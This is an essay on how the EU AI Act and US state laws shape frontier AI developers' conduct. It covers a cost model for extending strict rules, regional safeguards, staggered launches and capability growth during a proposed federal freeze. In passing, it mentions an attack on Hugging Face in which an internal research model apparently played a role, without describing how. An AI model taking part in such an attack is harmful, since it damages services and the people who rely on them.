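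Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to regulate AI more strictly than the United States. They were right about Congress but not entirely about the states, which require some things that the EU does not, such as the annual audit in Illinois. A law can influence conduct abroad without being the strictest on every point, as long as it contains some duty that others lack. Developers that comply with both the European and the state laws therefore meet a combined set of duties that no single government imposes.

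State laws now give Americans some legal protections in frontier AI, whereas in privacy they had such protections mostly because companies chose to provide them. Americans will keep these legal protections unless Congress preempts the state laws.

### When one version is cheaper than two

Siegmann and Anderljung describe two decisions that a company makes when the EU passes a strict rule. It decides whether to stay in the European market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. The second decision usually depends on cost. A company applies the strict standard everywhere when keeping two versions costs more than extending the standard to its other customers. In symbols, it extends the standard if:

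F + I > (v × N) + L − G

F is the yearly cost of running a second version, and I is the cost of working out which version each customer should get. N is the number of customers outside the strict market, and v is the yearly cost of protecting each of them. L is the profit the company loses if the strict version is less useful, and G is the value of any goodwill the company earns. The cost of complying in the strict market does not appear because the company pays it either way.

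The numbers in the next two examples are invented. In the first, a photo-sharing site has 10 million users in Europe and 50 million in the United States. European law gives users a right to have their data deleted. If the site offered Americans the same right, 1 percent of them would use it each year, and their 500,000 requests would cost $4 each in staff time and lost advertising, or $2 million in total. Limiting the right to Europeans would require checking where requests come from and keeping a separate policy, which would cost $200,000 a year.

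The site therefore saves $1.8 million a year by limiting the right to Europeans. It would extend the right to Americans only if their goodwill was worth more than that, or if a request cost less than 40 cents to handle. A larger American audience would raise the cost of extending the right but hardly change the cost of separating the two groups. So Frankenreiter's finding that larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike suggests some motive other than saving money.

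In the second example, a developer has trained one model to sell in Europe and the United States. It spends $10 million on a test, required in Europe, of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The results apply to the model in both markets, so the developer would save no money by ignoring them for American customers.

Suppose the test finds a serious problem. The developer fixes it for Europe, but the safer model is worse at legitimate biology, and selling it in the United States would reduce profit there by $15 million a year. Keeping the original model for Americans would mean updating and securing two models at a cost of $60 million a year, so the developer sells the safer model everywhere. If the safer model would reduce American profit by $100 million a year, the developer would keep both versions.

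Much depends on the $60 million, which Siegmann and Anderljung explain could be far lower if the two versions diverge late in development. If a rule changes the training data or the main training run, the versions need separate work from an early stage, which is expensive. If the developer can comply by adjusting a finished model or filtering its answers, the extra cost is small. Tesla, for example, reduced what Autopilot could do in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Developers can make many models safer after the main training run, so the expensive case applies only when the problem is difficult to fix that way.

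### Safeguards, launch dates and borders

Many AI safety duties apply while people are using a model. A developer may have to filter answers, check who is asking for dangerous information or employ people to watch for misuse. These costs grow with the number of users, unlike the cost of a single test. Siegmann and Anderljung mention a 2021 report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators. A company with a workforce like that could save a lot of money by limiting strict moderation to one region, and it can usually tell a user's region from their IP address.

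The rule therefore implies that safeguards of this kind will often apply only in the jurisdiction that requires them, as OpenAI's age check for Italian users did. Safeguards against catastrophic misuse are a partial exception. An attacker in Ohio could use an unfiltered American version against a hospital in Munich, and someone in Munich could disguise their location to use that version. A developer that weakened only the American version would leave Europeans exposed to the danger it had promised the AI Office to reduce. The AI Office could reasonably object, although it has not said it would.

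A developer can also launch in the United States and Europe on different dates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the biological weapons test takes six weeks and American sales bring in $5 million a week. By launching in the United States first, the developer would earn $30 million while it waited to launch in Europe. Americans would be using the model before the test was finished, and would benefit from any correction only later. In the second example, the test protected Americans as well as Europeans because the developer delayed both launches until it was finished. California limits staggered launches somewhat by requiring large developers to summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, but it does not specify how thorough those assessments must be.

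Some products have stayed out of Europe for longer. In October 2026, Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* listed Apple's new version of Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots as products that had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU. It connected the delays to European rules on data protection, competing services and AI.

Apple's case shows that a company can limit a product by both region and device. According to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*, Apple withheld its upgraded Siri from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU but not in the UK. iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá* adds that Apple released it on Macs and Vision Pro headsets in the EU. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, as it did over Apple Intelligence, and says the law would force it to give rival AI systems almost unlimited access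 to people's devices. It also has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out. Either way, American iPhone owners gained nothing from the European rule, because Apple didn't open its devices in Europe and had no reason to open them at home.

Withholding a whole model for long would cost a developer more than withholding a feature. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (*Internet Policy Review*), observes that users can switch between AI models fairly easily. A developer that stayed out of Europe would therefore lose customers to its rivals and might not get them back. A delay of a few weeks carries much less of that risk, so easy switching makes a permanent exit unlikely but does little to prevent late launches.

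A developer can also keep a model for its own use, and the AI Act may not reach a model that stays in-house. Privacy law has no close parallel, because a company that holds Europeans' personal data has duties under the GDPR even if it never sells the data. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's report. She argues that companies cannot assume such models fall outside the Act. If a court ruled that they do, the Act's model duties would not have applied to that research model.

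### What scholars expected from the AI Act

In August 2022, when the Act was still a proposal with no separate rules for general-purpose models, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of it would spread abroad through both companies and governments. They thought companies were most likely to extend the rules on medical devices and some other products that already had to pass safety checks. They were less certain about software for managing workers and about "foundation models", the general models on which other companies build products.

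Engler was more cautious the same year in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He made three predictions:

- Makers of regulated products would follow the EU rules widely, because changing a production line for one market is expensive, but foreign companies and governments would help write the technical standards.
- Online platforms such as LinkedIn would change worldwide because their algorithms use data from a connected network of users. Companies that build a separate hiring system for each client would follow the rules mainly in Europe.
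- Most websites with chatbots would tell all visitors that they were talking to a machine, because adding a notice is trivial. Phone apps might do so only in Europe, since companies already make different versions for different countries.

Nobody can yet check the forecasts about medical devices, LinkedIn or worker management, because the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The rule requiring chatbot notices has applied only since August 2026. If American websites now display such notices, part of the reason may be a California law passed in 2018, which requires certain large sites to disclose bots. Siegmann and Anderljung found no study of whether that law had spread.

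The rules for general-purpose models have applied for longer, and the results so far partly match the 2022 report's forecast. A single safety framework serves several markets, as the forecast implied, but developers had other reasons to write one, so it is unclear how much the EU contributed.

Siegmann and Anderljung also warned that companies might delay products in Europe or not launch them there, and that prediction has held up well. Their guess that much of the Digital Markets Act would not spread through companies' own choices has also held up well, at least in the case of Siri.

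The forecast about other governments has been less accurate. The two researchers expected some countries to use the AI Act as a model, but thought the US federal government was unlikely to. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, found few imitators. Peru had two laws that resembled the Act, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. In February 2025, all EU member states and China supported a joint statement on AI at a Paris summit, but the United States and the UK did not sign it. Crum notes that the statement shared many of the Act's concerns without naming it as a source.

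Siegmann and Anderljung thought the most likely route to a US federal law was for states to adopt European-style rules and for companies then to ask Congress for a national version. The states did act first, and the FRONTIER Act borrows from their laws, but the rules that spread came mostly from a Californian law.

Crum doubts that the Brussels effect is the right theory for AI. In the earlier cases, the EU regulated familiar harms caused by a few large platforms. With AI, he argues, nobody knows the full range of harms, and companies may want regulation because it helps customers trust their products. He also expects many firms to adapt AI to particular uses, and such products are easy to vary by country.

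Crum prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this theory, governments that face the same poorly understood problem try different rules, watch one another's results and copy what seems to work. Crum thinks the AI Act fits the theory because the Act leaves much of the detail to later standards and codes.

The theory describes the American states well, since New York and Illinois each adapted California's law to its own preferences. Crum's argument about a fragmented market is less convincing for the largest models, which a few companies train and sell worldwide. Experimentalist governance also does not predict whether a company will sell the same model in Ohio and France, which depends on the costs in the rule above.

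Crum also predicted that the Commission would move step by step toward a fine unless AI caused a major sudden crisis. The attack on Hugging Face was arguably such a crisis, but the Commission still spent the following months sending questions.

### How long lawmaking takes and how fast AI changes

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, the EU adopted it in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. The first large fine came in January 2019, seven years after the proposal, when the French regulator fined Google 50 million euros. Meta's record fine came more than four years later.

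The AI Act has moved at a similar speed to the GDPR. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Commission proposed it in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024. The duties for models began a year later, and Stan reported that the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, five years and four months after the proposal. If the first large fine came in the spring of 2028, it would come seven years after the proposal, as the GDPR's did.

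Websites were tracking people with cookies both when the Commission proposed the GDPR and when it took effect, so the law still suited its subject reasonably well despite the delay. ChatGPT appeared a year and a half after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the EU had to add a category for general-purpose models. California moved faster, introducing and passing SB 53 within 2025. The law took effect the following January, but six months later the Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the law's definition of a reportable incident.

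One common measure of AI progress is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, using a stricter success rate, estimated a doubling time of a little over four months. METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable, and a model's danger does not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

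At one doubling every four months, the length of the tasks that the best models can do would have grown eightfold in the year between the start of the AI Act's model duties and the start of enforcement. The table uses the same calculation to show how much further it could grow if Congress froze state laws on AI development for three years, as the June 2026 draft proposed. It assumes that the best models can do 16-hour tasks when the freeze begins. Because it extends the trend much further than the tests can confirm, it shows a range of possibilities rather than a forecast.

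| Pace of growth | Doublings in three years | Length of task at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling every four months | 9 | About 8,200 hours, or four years of full-time work |
| One doubling a year | 3 | 128 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work |

If growth continued at the faster pace, state laws written for models that can work alone for a day or two would still govern models that could run a research project lasting years. During the freeze, state legislators could not correct gaps in the rules on testing and incidents, or limit the use of AI to design new AI when such limits would matter most. California needed most of a year to pass SB 53, so new state rules might arrive four years after the freeze began. Meanwhile, Americans would depend on the federal duties in the bill that imposed the freeze, on how often officials updated those duties, and on the European rules that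 developers chose to apply in the United States.

If growth slowed to one doubling a year, the state laws of 2025 and 2026 would probably still suit the technology fairly well at the end of a three-year freeze. Congress would have time to test a national standard, and developers would avoid changing state requirements. The case for a freeze is much stronger in that situation, but nobody can know the pace in advance, and the freeze would be hard to lift early because Congress would have to pass another law.

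The history of privacy law shows that a freeze on state laws can delay protections even when technology changes slowly. If Congress had frozen state privacy laws from July 2022 to July 2025, it would have blocked 15 of the 24 comprehensive laws that states have now passed. Some of those states would probably have acted afterwards, but their residents would have waited longer for the right to delete their data, and Congress passed no general privacy law in those three years.
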